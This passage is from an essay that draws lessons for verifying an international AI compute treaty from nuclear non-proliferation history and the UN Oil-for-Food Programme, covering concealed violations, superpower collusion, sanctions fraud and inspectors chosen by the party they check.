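The secrecy extended to the American government. The ambassador in Tel Aviv and the State Department's head of Middle East policy both asked for a record of the September meeting and did not get one. The White House also ended the yearly American visits to Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, without telling the officials who were still trying to arrange the next one. The visits had been poor inspections because the Israelis restricted what the Americans could see. Still, by ending them Washington gave up a means of detection, as well as withholding what it already knew. In 1975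 the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb. Its officials feared that such a statement, if leaked, "would have the effect of fact".

Both fears that Carnegie and Carson describe appear in the papers on Israel. Officials worried that Egypt and Syria would seek Soviet nuclear protection, and a State Department paper predicted that other countries able to build the bomb would be more likely to do so. But Israel is an imperfect example of a treaty's supporter hiding a breach to save the treaty. Cohen and Burr report that Nixon and Kissinger had little faith in universal non-proliferation and distinguished between friends and foes. Carnegie and Carson answer that Nixon's support for the treaty grew while the concealment continued. That is a fair point, but it does not establish why he agreed to the concealment in 1969.

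Israel's nuclear programme was never fully secret. Egypt's president had warned of an Israeli bomb as early as 1960, and the New York Times reported in July 1970 that Washington assumed Israel had one. American officials expected such leaks but hoped that other governments could avoid responding as long as nothing was confirmed. The silence may have worked partly by giving those governments an excuse not to act.

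### The flash of 22 September 1979

A holder can also disclose a signal and dispute what it means. The United States used its Vela satellites to look for nuclear tests. On the night of 22 September 1979, one of them recorded a flash that American intelligence placed somewhere in the South Atlantic area (Burr and Cohen 2016, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*). It was a double flash, which is typical of a nuclear explosion in the air because the fireball flares, dims behind its own shock wave and then brightens again.

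Suspicion fell on Israel, perhaps with South African help. Neither country belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but both had joined the 1963 test ban, which a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere would have violated.

A panel of scientists working for the CIA concluded in October 1979 that the flash was probably a nuclear test. A larger White House panel thought a test unlikely and suggested that a meteoroid might have caused the signal. Wright and De Geer explain in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* that the White House panel had doubts because the satellite's two light sensors recorded different strengths for the second pulse.

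Many government scientists and officials rejected the White House finding, according to the National Security Archive (2006). A joint memorandum by the intelligence agencies concluded that the event was a nuclear explosion, according to the catalogue entry for the Wilson Center's *The 22 September 1979 Event*. One senior intelligence official called the White House study a "whitewash" influenced by "political considerations", according to a summary on the History News Network. Wright and De Geer re-examined the evidence in 2017 and found the flash "consistent with a nuclear explosion", according to Space.com's *The Vela Incident*. Their finding strengthens the case for a nuclear test but does not prove it, and the cause remains disputed.

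Washington had a motive for doubt. Carnegie and Carson report that after the flash, an internal memorandum on the problems publicity would create warned that the "nonproliferation stakes could be high". But officials would probably have written the same thing if they did not know what had happened. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the doubt was sincere, because the government that would have had to make the accusation also owned the satellite and chose the panel. The sensors proposed for AI data centres could leave similar room for argument. If a power meter showed more electricity than the declared work required, whoever held the meter could blame a fault in it or inefficient cooling.

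### A monitor that has to report

Carnegie and Carson suggest that a monitor with less discretion, such as an international organisation, may help. They replace E in their game with a monitor that must report every violation it sees. Silence then means that A is innocent, *r* falls to zero, and B has no reason to arm on suspicion.

The drawback is that the monitor also reveals breaches that nobody can reverse, and some of these lead B to arm. They conclude that an enforcer with discretion can prevent more violations in the short term, while compulsory reporting makes the rules more credible over time. They also think it plausible that governments strengthened the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, partly because American concealment of Iraq's programme had come to light.

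The remedy is limited by the information the organisation itself has. Until 1991 the agency's inspectors visited only the facilities that governments chose to declare, and they had never carried out a special inspection of a suspicious site. Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the agency, wrote that it was "a beat cop with a blindfold" against governments determined to hide their work. Effective monitoring usually depended on intelligence from member states, and a duty to report does not bind a government when it decides what intelligence to share.

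Suppose an organisation's inspectors detect 20% of violations and a member's intelligence service independently detects 80%. If the member shares everything it finds, the organisation exposes 1 − (0.8 × 0.2) = 84% of violations. If the member shares a random half, the organisation exposes 1 − (0.8 × 0.6) = 52%. But the member would not choose at random, and it may share nothing about violations it thinks are irreversible and likely to spread. The chance of exposing those violations would then fall to the inspectors' own 20%.

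## The Non-Proliferation Treaty as collusion between the superpowers

Washington mostly acted alone when it kept quiet about the Israeli and Pakistani bombs, but it worked with the Soviet Union on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two governments began drafting the treaty in the mid-1960s, while they were backing opposite sides in Vietnam. Ireland and other states had been asking for such an agreement since the 1950s, according to Gibbons (2021).

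One familiar explanation of the treaty, retold by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), is that it was a grand bargain in which states without the bomb accepted rules that met their core interests and temporarily tolerated the weapons others already had. Another is that the nuclear powers formed a cartel and imposed the rules on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the two. They argue that the superpowers could stop the bomb from spreading widely only by jointly coercing some states, and that they could manage this only because most other states complied voluntarily.

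According to *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of scholarly reviews (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the two political scientists chose the word "collusion" over "cooperation" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain other states.

### Why the superpowers stopped helping their allies

For years each superpower saw advantages in letting selected clients have nuclear weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, this is why there was no treaty in the 1950s. The United States shared some nuclear technology with its NATO allies and stationed weapons with them. By 1960 a congressional committee was finding that American control over some of those weapons had become dangerously weak.

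The French and Chinese nuclear tests set off an argument in Washington over whether to prevent all further spread, let a few more allies have the bomb, or accept a world with many nuclear powers, according to *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (Dalton, 2026). France was quarrelling with the United States inside NATO, and China had fallen out with Moscow. Coe and Vaynman think this experience taught both superpowers that an ally with its own bomb is harder to control. Each therefore had a reason to deny the bomb to its allies as well as its enemies.

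The superpowers still needed each other, because sharing the work of coercion reduced the burden on each and protected each from exploitation by the other. If Washington had restrained West Germany while Moscow armed an ally of its own, the American effort would have strengthened the Soviet side.

Coe and Vaynman model this as a formal game, but a much simpler calculation shows why the argument needs both coercion and voluntary compliance. Suppose stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is worth 30 to each superpower, and coercing one determined state costs 10.

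| Determined states | Cost to one superpower acting alone | Cost to each if they share | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10 | Yes, even alone |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | Only if they share |
| 8 | 80 | 40 | No |

If the benefit is *v* and the cost of coercing each state is *c*, one superpower will coerce at most *v*/*c* states, here three, and two that share the cost will coerce at most 2*v*/*c*, here six. If more states than that need to be coerced, even joint enforcement collapses. Voluntary compliance keeps the number who need coercing low enough, and it depends in turn on enforcement, because a government is more willing to give up the bomb if it expects the superpowers to stop its rivals from getting one.

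The full model assumes that only the superpowers can stop a state that has decided to seek nuclear weapons. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviewed the paper for the 2017 forum, objects that Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The Syrian case is a fair counterexample, but the Iraqi one is weaker because Iraq's secret programme continued after the bombing.

### The evidence for collusion

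Coe and Vaynman document how the superpowers worked together to negotiate and enforce the treaty. The reviews in Maddux and Macdonald summarise the evidence that the superpowers pressed reluctant states to accept the treaty, responded to suspicious nuclear activity, and refused to help or reassure states that wanted the bomb. Coe and Vaynman also report that their data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it support their theory. The Soviet tip-off about South Africa's planned nuclear test in 1977 fits the same pattern.

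Another example is the control of nuclear exports, where the United States seems to have had less trouble with the Soviet Union than with its own allies. After India's 1974 test, exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. According to Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), in *Forum, No. 8*, another set of reviews, the Soviet Union supported the group early and France was the main holdout. Henry Kissinger remarked that the Western European allies had been the "most troublesome". The United States was also pressing West Germany over a 1975 deal to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing plants, either of which can produce material for a bomb. By 1976 it was clear that Brazil would not get the most sensitive technology.

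Nuti, who has written several studies of Italian nuclear policy, disputes two of Coe and Vaynman's historical claims. The first is that Italy was an early supporter of the treaty that needed only some diplomatic attention. Nuti calls this "plainly wrong" because Italy fought the treaty hard and gave up its resistance only in 1975. One error does not invalidate the data set, but this one matters more than most because the theory depends on a large group of states having joined voluntarily. The second is that neither superpower interfered with nuclear matters in the other's bloc. Nuti points out that the United States used the prospect of nuclear exports to encourage Romania's independence from Moscow.

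More importantly, he doubts that trouble with France and China drove the change. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, he argues, the United States could no longer risk letting allies share control of weapons that might start a war. Both superpowers needed to stabilise Europe, and Moscow's main fear was a West German bomb. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said, "The treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany), and added that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension.

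Nuti is probably right that the paper gives too little weight to Germany. James Cameron similarly treats Cold War arms control as a way for both superpowers to contain challenges to their dominance that might lead to war between them. But Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded once they had settled the treaty's wording. His account mainly changes how long we should expect such collusion to last. If the collusion came from a particular balance of missiles and a particular fear about Germany, it could weaken once either changed.

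The superpowers both stayed quiet about India's 1974 nuclear test, and they needed no agreement or common motive to do so. Indian criticism of the treaty in 1967 and 1968 had annoyed Moscow because it might encourage similar opposition in West Germany. By 1974 West Germany had signed, and a nuclear India might be useful against China, so the Soviet Union did not criticise the test. The United States held back to protect the treaty. Giving verification layers to parties with different interests therefore offers less protection than it seems to, since each may have its own reason to stay silent about the same event.

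### Rewards and threats

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, explains how the superpowers could bring so many states into the regime without making unnecessary concessions. One treaty with the same terms for everyone takes little effort to negotiate, but terms generous enough for the most reluctant state would give the others more than they need to join. He therefore expects the superpowers to use the treaty for states that are easy to persuade, individual deals for more reluctant ones, and punishment for those that would require too many concessions.

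His model begins with two neighbours in an arms race. Building nuclear weapons costs each *c*. If only one builds them, it gains influence worth *z* and its neighbour loses *z*. If both build them, each spends *c* and neither gains influence. The superpowers offer a reward *a* for joining the treaty and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out.

If its neighbour joins and complies, a state gets *a* by doing the same and *z* − *c* − *d* by arming. If its neighbour arms, it gets *a* − *z* by complying and −*c* − *d* by arming. Either way, it prefers to join and comply over staying out when

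*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*.

Suppose weapons cost 2 to build. A state with a mild rivalry, where *z* is 3, needs rewards and threats worth 1 to join the treaty. A state with a *z* of 6 needs 4, and one with a *z* of 12 needs 10. If the treaty alone provides 2, the first state joins on the standard terms and the second needs another 2, perhaps from a promise of military protection. The third needs another 8, and the superpowers may prefer to leave it out and punish it.

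Verdier puts Sweden among the states that needed only the treaty to forgo nuclear weapons. In 1963 its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans that Sweden could build a bomb quickly but did not want to, and that its choice would depend on West Germany. South Korea needed threats and a promise that American troops would stay. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

This account is more convincing than a pure bargain or a pure cartel, and it agrees with Coe and Vaynman on the main point, that different states complied for different reasons. However, Verdier treats the nuclear powers as a single player and leaves their dealings with each other out of the model. A state that joins and then cheats escapes detection with probability *q*, and if it is caught, the superpowers punish it. The model cannot represent a case like Washington's silence about Iraq, and it does not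 address who checks the nuclear powers.

### Strict checks on others and none on disarmament

The treaty's main duties come with very different checks. doc.surf's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* sets out the first three articles, which cover inspections and the spread of weapons. In Article VI, every party also promises "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

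| Duty | Who owes it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Not to acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) | Non-nuclear states | The International Atomic Energy Agency, under Article III |
| Not to help non-nuclear states acquire them (Article I) | The five nuclear-weapon states | No inspection body |
| To negotiate on disarmament (Article VI) | All parties, but chiefly the five | No inspection body |

A non-nuclear state must accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspections, on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states have no comparable obligation. Each has voluntarily offered the agency a list of facilities, excluding military sites, from which the agency may choose which to inspect. This has some logic, because inspectors look for material diverted to weapons, and these five are allowed to have weapons. But inspections in the five therefore don't check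 whether they are meeting the duty that matters most to everyone else.

The superpowers worked hard to close gaps in the checks on other states. At first, a country outside the treaty could import nuclear material if it accepted safeguards on only the plant that used it, a lighter burden than members bore. According to Verdier, the United States and the Soviet Union controlled almost all supplies of nuclear fuel until 1977, and they began to demand safeguards on the buyer's whole nuclear programme, which removed an advantage of staying outside the treaty.

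They showed no such energy over Article VI, the promise to pursue disarmament negotiations. Verdier writes that they never delivered on it, and that this failure has caused trouble at every conference to review the treaty. In his introduction to the 2015 forum, the historian Francis Gavin doubts that either superpower took the article very seriously. At the first review conference, in 1975, non-nuclear states harshly criticised both for their lack of progress but could not compel either to do more.

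Two rivals can thus verify everyone else strictly while being lax about duties that they both dislike. Better monitoring would not have solved this, because Article VI sets no warhead limit or deadline that either superpower could have caught the other breaking. Everyone could already see that both still had enormous arsenals, and the Soviet one kept growing into the 1980s. With the test leaks, the rivals detected breaches and kept quiet about them, whereas here they wrote the treaty and left their own duty too vague to check. A two-power AI regime could have the same fault if it combined detailed inspections of other countries' data centres with only a vague promise about the two powers' own.

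The superpowers could verify limits on each other when they wanted to. The best of the strategic arms agreements from 1972 onward had strong verification, and each side had good reason to look for cheating because it feared the other's missiles. But each agreement was bilateral and covered only the few types of weapon that both sides were willing to limit. Non-nuclear states had no part in the checking and could not use it to enforce Article VI.

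The superpowers' neglect of disarmament may have done less damage to non-proliferation than critics suppose. Some of the treaty's negotiators feared that growing superpower arsenals would prompt other nations to build nuclear weapons, according to NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021). But Scheinman (2021), in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, finds only thin evidence that steps towards disarmament affect whether particular states seek nuclear weapons. Gavin points out that American promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons helped persuade those allies not to build their own, and that these promises required more American weapons. That is a serious argument for keeping a large arsenal, though it offers little to a government that joined the treaty hoping for disarmament.

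### Collusion that helped third parties

Most states hold no verification layer in the nuclear system, and many of them probably gained from the collusion. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, although earlier studies had found otherwise. One reason to be cautious about the earlier findings is that comparing the treaty's members with non-members would miss part of the effect if the superpowers also restrained states outside the treaty. Both groups would then have fewer bombs than they would have had without the treaty.

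It is hard to say how much of the restraint came from collusion. Bell and colleagues (2023) explain American success first by the country's military, economic and civilian nuclear strength, and then by agreement between its political parties. Gavin gives much of the credit to sanctions and alliances. But American pressure would have worked less well if Moscow had offered a bomb to every state that Washington refused. Part of the Soviet contribution was holding back, which is easy to undervalue because it produced few visible events.

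The collusion, in Coe and Vaynman's sense, hurt states that wanted a bomb and could not get one, and it probably made their neighbours safer. The superpowers' failure to disarm under Article VI instead hurt states that had given up the bomb and relied on the superpowers' promise. Often these were the same states that benefited from the strict safeguards. Mexico, for instance, joined early and gained from the restraint that the treaty imposed on others, but could not make the superpowers disarm. Whether a third party should welcome collusion between its verifiers therefore depends on the rule, even when the verifiers are the same two rivals.

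### Whether the collusion survives

In a 2017 review of Coe and Vaynman's theory, Julia Macdonald noted that they had built it for a world with two superpowers, and asked whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had. Petrovics (2026) gives a mostly discouraging answer in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a policy brief from the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint. Russia and China once supported sanctions over the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes but now obstruct them.

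Russia and China have each acquired a reason to protect the states they once helped to restrain. Russia buys arms from Iran and North Korea for its war in Ukraine. China imports more than twice as much Iranian oil as it did before 2020, and since 2018 it has called for relief from the sanctions on North Korea. The United States contributed to the breakdown in cooperation by leaving the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Russia and China also resist stricter inspections and oppose letting the International Atomic Energy Agency use information from third parties. The United States can still disclose what it knows about North Korea's nuclear programme, but it has little hope of constraining the programme without Chinese help.

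Petrovics argues that cooperation is still in the interests of the United States, Russia and China. If Russia and China let their partners' programmes grow, they may face new nuclear weapons in Japan, South Korea or Europe. She recommends starting with crisis hotlines and a one-year extension of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, then working towards limits that include China. She is right about the common interest, but it may not be enough. The three governments would have to agree on who bears the burden of coercion, and each would have to trust the other two to restrain their own partners.

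The United States may also be less willing than it was to stop its allies from acquiring the bomb. Letting them do so was a marginal idea among American defence experts in 2016, but by 2026 they were discussing it openly, according to CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation*.

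## The UN Oil-for-Food Programme: many separate checks and few holders willing to report

The nuclear cases mostly involved one or two governments watching other states with their own instruments. The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq came closer to adversarial separation, because it split the checking among fifteen governments, several UN offices and a few private firms. Some of those governments were rivals, and they disagreed about whether Iraq should still be under sanctions.

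The sanctions began in August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait and the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. After the Gulf War the Council decided to keep the ban until Iraq showed that it had given up its prohibited weapons. The ban hurt ordinary Iraqis, so in 1996 the UN and Iraq agreed that Iraq could sell oil if the buyers paid into an account that the UN controlled. Most of the money would go to food, medicine and other civilian goods, and the rest to war compensation, weapons inspections and the UN's costs.

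Iraq had sold $64.2 billion of oil in this way by 2003, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005). The UN secretary-general set up the committee under Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and it drew on Iraqi ministry records that became available after the 2003 invasion.

Iraq chose who bought its oil and, outside the Kurdish north, who supplied its goods. It used this freedom to reward countries that favoured lifting the sanctions, above all Russia, France and China, all permanent members of the Security Council.

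### The checks and who held them

| Check | Holder | What the holder could see |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of oil prices and goods contracts | The sanctions committee, made up of all 15 Security Council members | Proposed prices and contracts |
| Oil pricing | UN oil overseers, experts from the oil trade | Iraq's price proposals, market prices and the names of buyers |
| Pricing of goods | Customs experts in the UN's Office of the Iraq Programme | Contracts and suppliers' explanations |
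| Oil loading | Saybolt, a Dutch inspection firm | Oil going into tankers or leaving by the approved pipeline |
| Goods entering Iraq | Lloyd's Register, a British firm, then Cotecna, a Swiss one | Shipments at four entry points |
| Payments | BNP, a French bank | Money entering and leaving the UN account |
| Shipping | The Multinational Interception Force, a US-led group of navies | Ships in the Gulf |

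None of these holders could directly see payments a company made privately to Iraq. The overseers and customs experts could only infer them from unusual prices.

### Income inside the programme and smuggling outside it

Iraq took money inside the programme in two ways. The first was a surcharge on oil buyers, which began in autumn 2000 and was usually 25 to 30 cents a barrel from January 2001. Buyers paid it into Iraqi accounts in Jordan and Lebanon or in cash at Iraqi embassies. They could afford it because Iraq pressed for official prices below the market. In September 2001, they could resell the oil for about 40 cents a barrel more than they had paid the UN account. A buyer who gave Iraq 30 cents kept 10, twice the profit that the overseers thought normal.

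The other method was a kickback on goods. A supplier that wanted $100,000 for a shipment would write $110,000 into the contract, collect the full amount from the UN account and pay $10,000 back to Iraq. Some suppliers disguised the extra as a fee for after-sales service or for transport inside Iraq.

Iraq collected $228.8 million in surcharges and at least $1.6 billion in kickbacks. When the inquiry published its final findings, Dawn reported that nearly half of the 4,500 companies in the programme had paid one or the other.

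Smuggling outside the programme brought in more than surcharges and kickbacks within it, though estimates differ widely. The US Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimated in *Observations on the Management and Oversight of the Oil for Food Program* (2004) that smuggling brought in $5.7 billion between 1997 and 2002, and surcharges and kickbacks $4.4 billion. A CIA investigation that year put the figures at $10.9 billion and $1.7 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The inquiry later put payments inside the programme at $1.8 billion, close to the CIA's figure, so the GAO's $4.4 billion was probably much too high.

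### Who knew about the surcharges

Rivalry had weakened the check on oil prices before the surcharges began. The sanctions committee's rules called for at least four overseers, but by mid-1998 two had resigned and the United States and China could not agree on replacements. China thought it had been promised the next post, while the United States did not trust a team of Russian, French and Chinese overseers. After the French overseer left in June 1999, Alexandre Kramar, a Russian, did the job alone for more than a year.

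In November 1998, the trade paper *Platts Oilgram News* had warned that low official prices and a crowd of unknown middlemen left room for secret payments to Iraq. One of its sources was Maurice Lorenz, a recently retired American overseer. Kramar dismissed the article as "groundless allegations". He later told investigators that his low opinion of the journalist came from David Chalmers, a Texas oilman who often wrote to the overseers asking for lower prices. American prosecutors eventually charged Chalmers with taking part in the surcharge scheme. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee found that his company, Bayoil, had financed surcharges in early 2001 by paying more to the intermediaries who passed them on.

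The overseers did much better after August 2000, when the secretary-general appointed two more, from the Netherlands and Denmark. In December all three, including Kramar, told the sanctions committee that Iraq was demanding surcharges, and they sent every buyer a written warning. In February 2001 the French representative added that, according to a reliable source, all of Iraq's customers had to pay the surcharges. The overseers had satisfied the exposure condition, at least within the committee, but the surcharges continued for another year and a half.

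Russia had the most to lose from a crackdown. Its companies, several of them state-owned, bought $19.3 billion of Iraqi oil, nearly a third of the total. Russian companies delivered more than $52 million in surcharges to the Iraqi embassy in Moscow, mostly in cash that diplomats then flew to Baghdad. In March 2001 Russian diplomats told the sanctions committee that the committee had no evidence of a violation. France and China also objected to an American plan to admit only experienced and creditworthy buyers. In August 2002 a Russian representative acknowledged the surcharges while presenting Iraq's terms for ending them, but Russian officials later went back to questioning whether the surcharges had existed.

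Britain was one of the accusers, but a French official recalled that it had registered about 100 of the 735 approved oil buyers, many under the names of unknown individuals. When he suggested removing them, British officials replied that their rules did not allow it without evidence of wrongdoing.

### One objection could block a punishment or a price

The Independent Inquiry Committee attributes much of the inaction to the sanctions committee's rule that all fifteen members had to agree. If each member independently had a 10% chance of preferring to do nothing, the chance of a response would depend heavily on the voting rule.

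| Voting rule | Chance of a response |
|---|---|
| All 15 members must agree | 0.9¹⁵ = 21% |
| Nine votes, including all five permanent members | About 0.9⁵ = 59% |
| Any nine votes | More than 99.9% |

The Security Council itself uses the second rule for important decisions. It would have helped overcome scattered objections but not Russia's, because Russia could have vetoed any measure. In September 2001 France suggested majority voting in the sanctions committee, but nobody took up the idea. Unanimity was a bad rule, but the larger problem was that a government with a financial interest in the surcharges had a veto.

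A single government could block a proposed oil price, however, because prices took effect only if no member objected. The committee had been approving each month's pricing formula in advance, and Iraq had often asked for a lower price when the market fell but seldom for a higher one when it rose. From October 2001, Britain and the United States began withholding approval until the oil had left port and they could compare the formula with actual market prices. This "retroactive pricing", which one of the overseers had suggested, left buyers much less margin from which to pay Iraq. Russia and China protested but could not force an approval. Iraq dropped the surcharge in September 2002 after its oil sales fell.

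This is the best example in the programme of rivals checking each other. It also reduced oil sales, which left less money for food and medicine. The overseers estimated that an earlier dispute over surcharges, in the winter of 2000–2001, had kept about $2.2 billion of oil off the market. That is nearly ten times what Iraq ever earned from surcharges. Iraq may have sold much of that oil later, but Iraqis needed the supplies at the time.

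### Kickbacks on goods

Kickbacks earned Iraq about seven times as much as surcharges and caused far less argument. Reports of them also began earlier. *Al-Hayat*, an Arabic newspaper in London, described Iraq's demands in November 1997, and an American diplomat told journalists about payments to Iraqi officials two years later. In November 2000 French officials learned that Iraq's trade minister had openly asked for 10% at a trade fair in Baghdad. They warned the French exhibitors not to pay, but the sanctions committee did not discuss the incident when it met the next month.

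The UN's own office also disclosed little. In early 2001 its staff told the sanctions committee that they had received no formal complaints about kickbacks, although they had received complaints, some of them in writing. The Independent Inquiry Committee concluded that Benon Sevan, who ran the office, was secretly obtaining rights to Iraqi oil for a small trading company and made nearly $150,000 from it. That gave him a reason to avoid a quarrel with Baghdad, but it does not prove that this was why his office said so little.

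In March 2001 the United States proposed that the committee at least warn companies not to pay kickbacks, but the members never agreed. The next month a British diplomat sent the UN office a list of 15 contracts with suspicious payment terms. Of these, 14 went ahead and suppliers completed 11. Iraqi records show that Iraq demanded kickbacks on at least ten of those 11. Britain had let most of the contracts through because Iraqis needed the goods. It did not show the list to the whole committee, where the diplomat expected it to become "yet another agenda item in limbo".

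In 2001 and 2002 the UN's customs experts flagged at least 70 contracts as overpriced, including one that priced computers at about twice their market value. Members of the sanctions committee apparently blocked only one of the 70 because of its price. The United States and Britain imposed nearly all the holds on goods contracts, at a ratio of about nine to one, but they were mainly looking for goods with military uses. Jean-David Levitte, a former French ambassador to the UN, later wrote that only these two governments had received the complete contracts, so they were best placed to notice fraud.

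Levitte had a point, though it also suited France, whose companies sold Iraq $3 billion of goods. Washington and London also had some excuse. From late 1999, the Council introduced faster procedures that let the UN office approve many civilian goods by itself, and the office approved at least 28 of the 70 flagged contracts this way. Proof was also hard to get. Crude oil has a published market price, but the programme bought thousands of different products, and a company paying kickbacks was unlikely to report itself.

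Even so, the two governments could have blocked many more overpriced contracts, but France, Russia and China were already accusing them of harming Iraqi civilians by delaying goods. Holding up another contract over a 10% overcharge would probably have brought more criticism while depriving Iraq of only a fairly small sum.

### Smuggling to Jordan, Turkey and Syria

Iraq's oil trade with its neighbours was well known. Jordan reported its imports to the sanctions committee in the early 1990s, and the committee "took note" of them without settling whether they were legal. Jordan later stopped reporting, and the committee did not respond. Turkey had a formal trade protocol with Iraq, and an attempt to bring that trade inside the programme failed. Syria also had a trade protocol with Iraq, as well as a pipeline.

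Jordan and Turkey had both asked the UN for relief from the economic damage the sanctions caused them. Both were also American partners, and Turkey was a NATO member, so Washington had an obvious reason not to press them hard. This is an inference from the circumstances, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about Russia and the surcharges. In early 2003, tankers carried illegal oil from the Iraqi port of Khor al-Amaya in a trade linked to Jordan. *Illegal Surcharges on Oil-for-Food Contracts and Illegal Oil Shipments from Khor al-Amaya* (2005), by the minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined how much the United States had known about the shipments.

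Syria was a more awkward case because it joined the Security Council in 2002 and so sat on the sanctions committee. Under the unanimity rule, the committee could not have acted against Syria's pipeline without Syria's consent.

Council members thus tolerated different violations for different reasons, without needing to coordinate. Russia protected its oil buyers, the United States and Britain let kickbacks through while they searched for military goods, and members on more than one side supported Iraq's trade with its neighbours. According to a United Nations press release, Volcker told member states that "the politicization of the process" stood out, as well as individual corruption.

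### The tanker Essex

In May and August 2001 the tanker Essex took on oil at Mina al-Bakr, Iraq's approved port in the Gulf. Saybolt's inspectors watched the authorised loading and left the ship. Iraqi workers then pumped in about 500,000 extra barrels over the two visits, worth some $10 million. MEED's *US gets tough on Iraqi sanctions* reported that the contract holder was a French firm, which had sold the oil on to the trading company Trafigura.

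The ship's Greek captain exposed the scheme by writing to the UN and to the American embassy in Athens. At Washington's request, the Dutch navy intercepted the Essex near Curaçao. By then some of its cargo had reportedly been unloaded in Texas, according to Reuters' *U.N. Accuses Iraq of Illegal Oil Shipments* (2001). Oil traders said such loadings had been going on for about a year, but this was the first time Sevan's office had given the sanctions committee what it regarded as proof. Iraq denied the allegations.

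Iraq also allegedly paid one of Saybolt's inspectors in connection with the loadings. Saybolt's general counsel testified at a U.S. Senate (2005) hearing on the programme's inspection firms. Even if the inspectors were honest, the check had a serious gap because it ended before the ship sailed. An inspector who visits an AI data centre on an agreed date and then leaves could similarly miss a forbidden training run.

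The captain was not responsible for any of the checks, but his letter achieved more than the inspectors' reports had. A specific ship with a named witness was much harder to dismiss than a suspicious price. The sanctions committee took up the case on 6 November. Its members agreed that they should prevent a repetition and asked the UN office for a detailed plan, according to UN News' *Iraq*.

Reporting problems was harder for employees inside the system. Rehan Mullick, who worked for the UN in Baghdad, repeatedly warned that Iraq was diverting humanitarian supplies. A speaker told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that the UN isolated Mullick, demoted him and then let him go.

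| Violation | Early warning from outside | Layer-holder who spoke up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil surcharges | Trade press, November 1998 | UN oil overseers, December 2000 | Britain and the United States changed the pricing in October 2001 |
| Kickbacks on goods | *Al-Hayat*, November 1997 | The United States, November 1999, and later Britain | No agreed measures before the 2003 war |
| Extra oil on the Essex | The ship's captain, 2001 | Head of the UN office, after the captain's letter | Interception at sea and a request for new safeguards |

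Holders did speak up, but usually after an outsider had. According to GAO, the reports of the UN's external auditors contained no findings of fraud. The full extent of the corruption emerged only after the Iraqi government had fallen and investigators could read its accounts.

### What the sanctions still achieved

The programme delivered about $31 billion of humanitarian aid, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned from Oil for Food Program* (2006). Iraq extracted $1.8 billion from the programme, less than 3% of the value of the oil sold, so most of the money stayed under UN control. The naval patrols took risks to limit smuggling by sea. In November 2001, two American servicemen went missing, presumed dead, when a ship they had boarded sank.

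More importantly, Iraq did not rebuild its arsenal. Searchers found no new stockpiles of banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. The sanctions deserve some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much because UN inspectors had also destroyed many weapons during the 1990s, and American and British bombing had damaged military sites.

The United States and Britain took the check on military goods far more seriously than the check on prices. Both sent contracts to several government departments for review and accepted years of criticism for the delays. They had good reason to, because a rearmed Iraq might threaten their forces and allies, whereas an overpriced contract mainly cost Iraqi civilians.

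Senior Iraqi officials still got some goods to the military and intelligence services by telling civilian ministries, especially agriculture, to order them. These were most often vehicles, particularly trucks, which are much easier to pass off as civilian than missile parts.

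## Auditors and equipment vendors chosen by the party they check

The UN hired the firms that inspected Iraq's trade, but many other inspection systems let the inspected party choose its inspector. Companies pick the accountants who audit their books, and in some countries factories pick the laboratories that measure their emissions. An AI treaty could easily end up with a similar arrangement, because AI companies already buy chips and safety tests from outside suppliers, and their governments will prefer suppliers they trust with secrets.

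The treaty might describe a supplier chosen by the host as a neutral vendor, meaning an outside firm or institute that provides equipment, audits or attestation (signed evidence of what a chip is running) and is supposedly independent of the host. If the host can influence the vendor, it controls a layer of verification that the other parties think someone else controls.

### Influence without a bribe

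Investigators could look for the payment that Iraq allegedly made to an inspector over the tanker Essex. A host that chooses its own vendor rarely needs to risk such a payment. It can offer a fee too low to cover thorough work, or drop a vendor that reports a violation and blame the cost or a change of plans. Other firms hoping for the contract will notice what happened. Nobody has to mention concealment, and investigators would find only ordinary fees in the accounts.

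The host's choice can weaken a check even if every vendor is honest, because honest vendors differ in how they treat doubtful readings. Suppose half are strict and report 80% of violations, and half are lenient and report 20%. The host picks one at random, breaks the rule every year and replaces any vendor that reports it. A strict vendor has a 20% chance of lasting the first year and a lenient one has an 80% chance, so a vendor that lasts a year is lenient with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 80%. For a vendor that lasts two years, the probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 94%.

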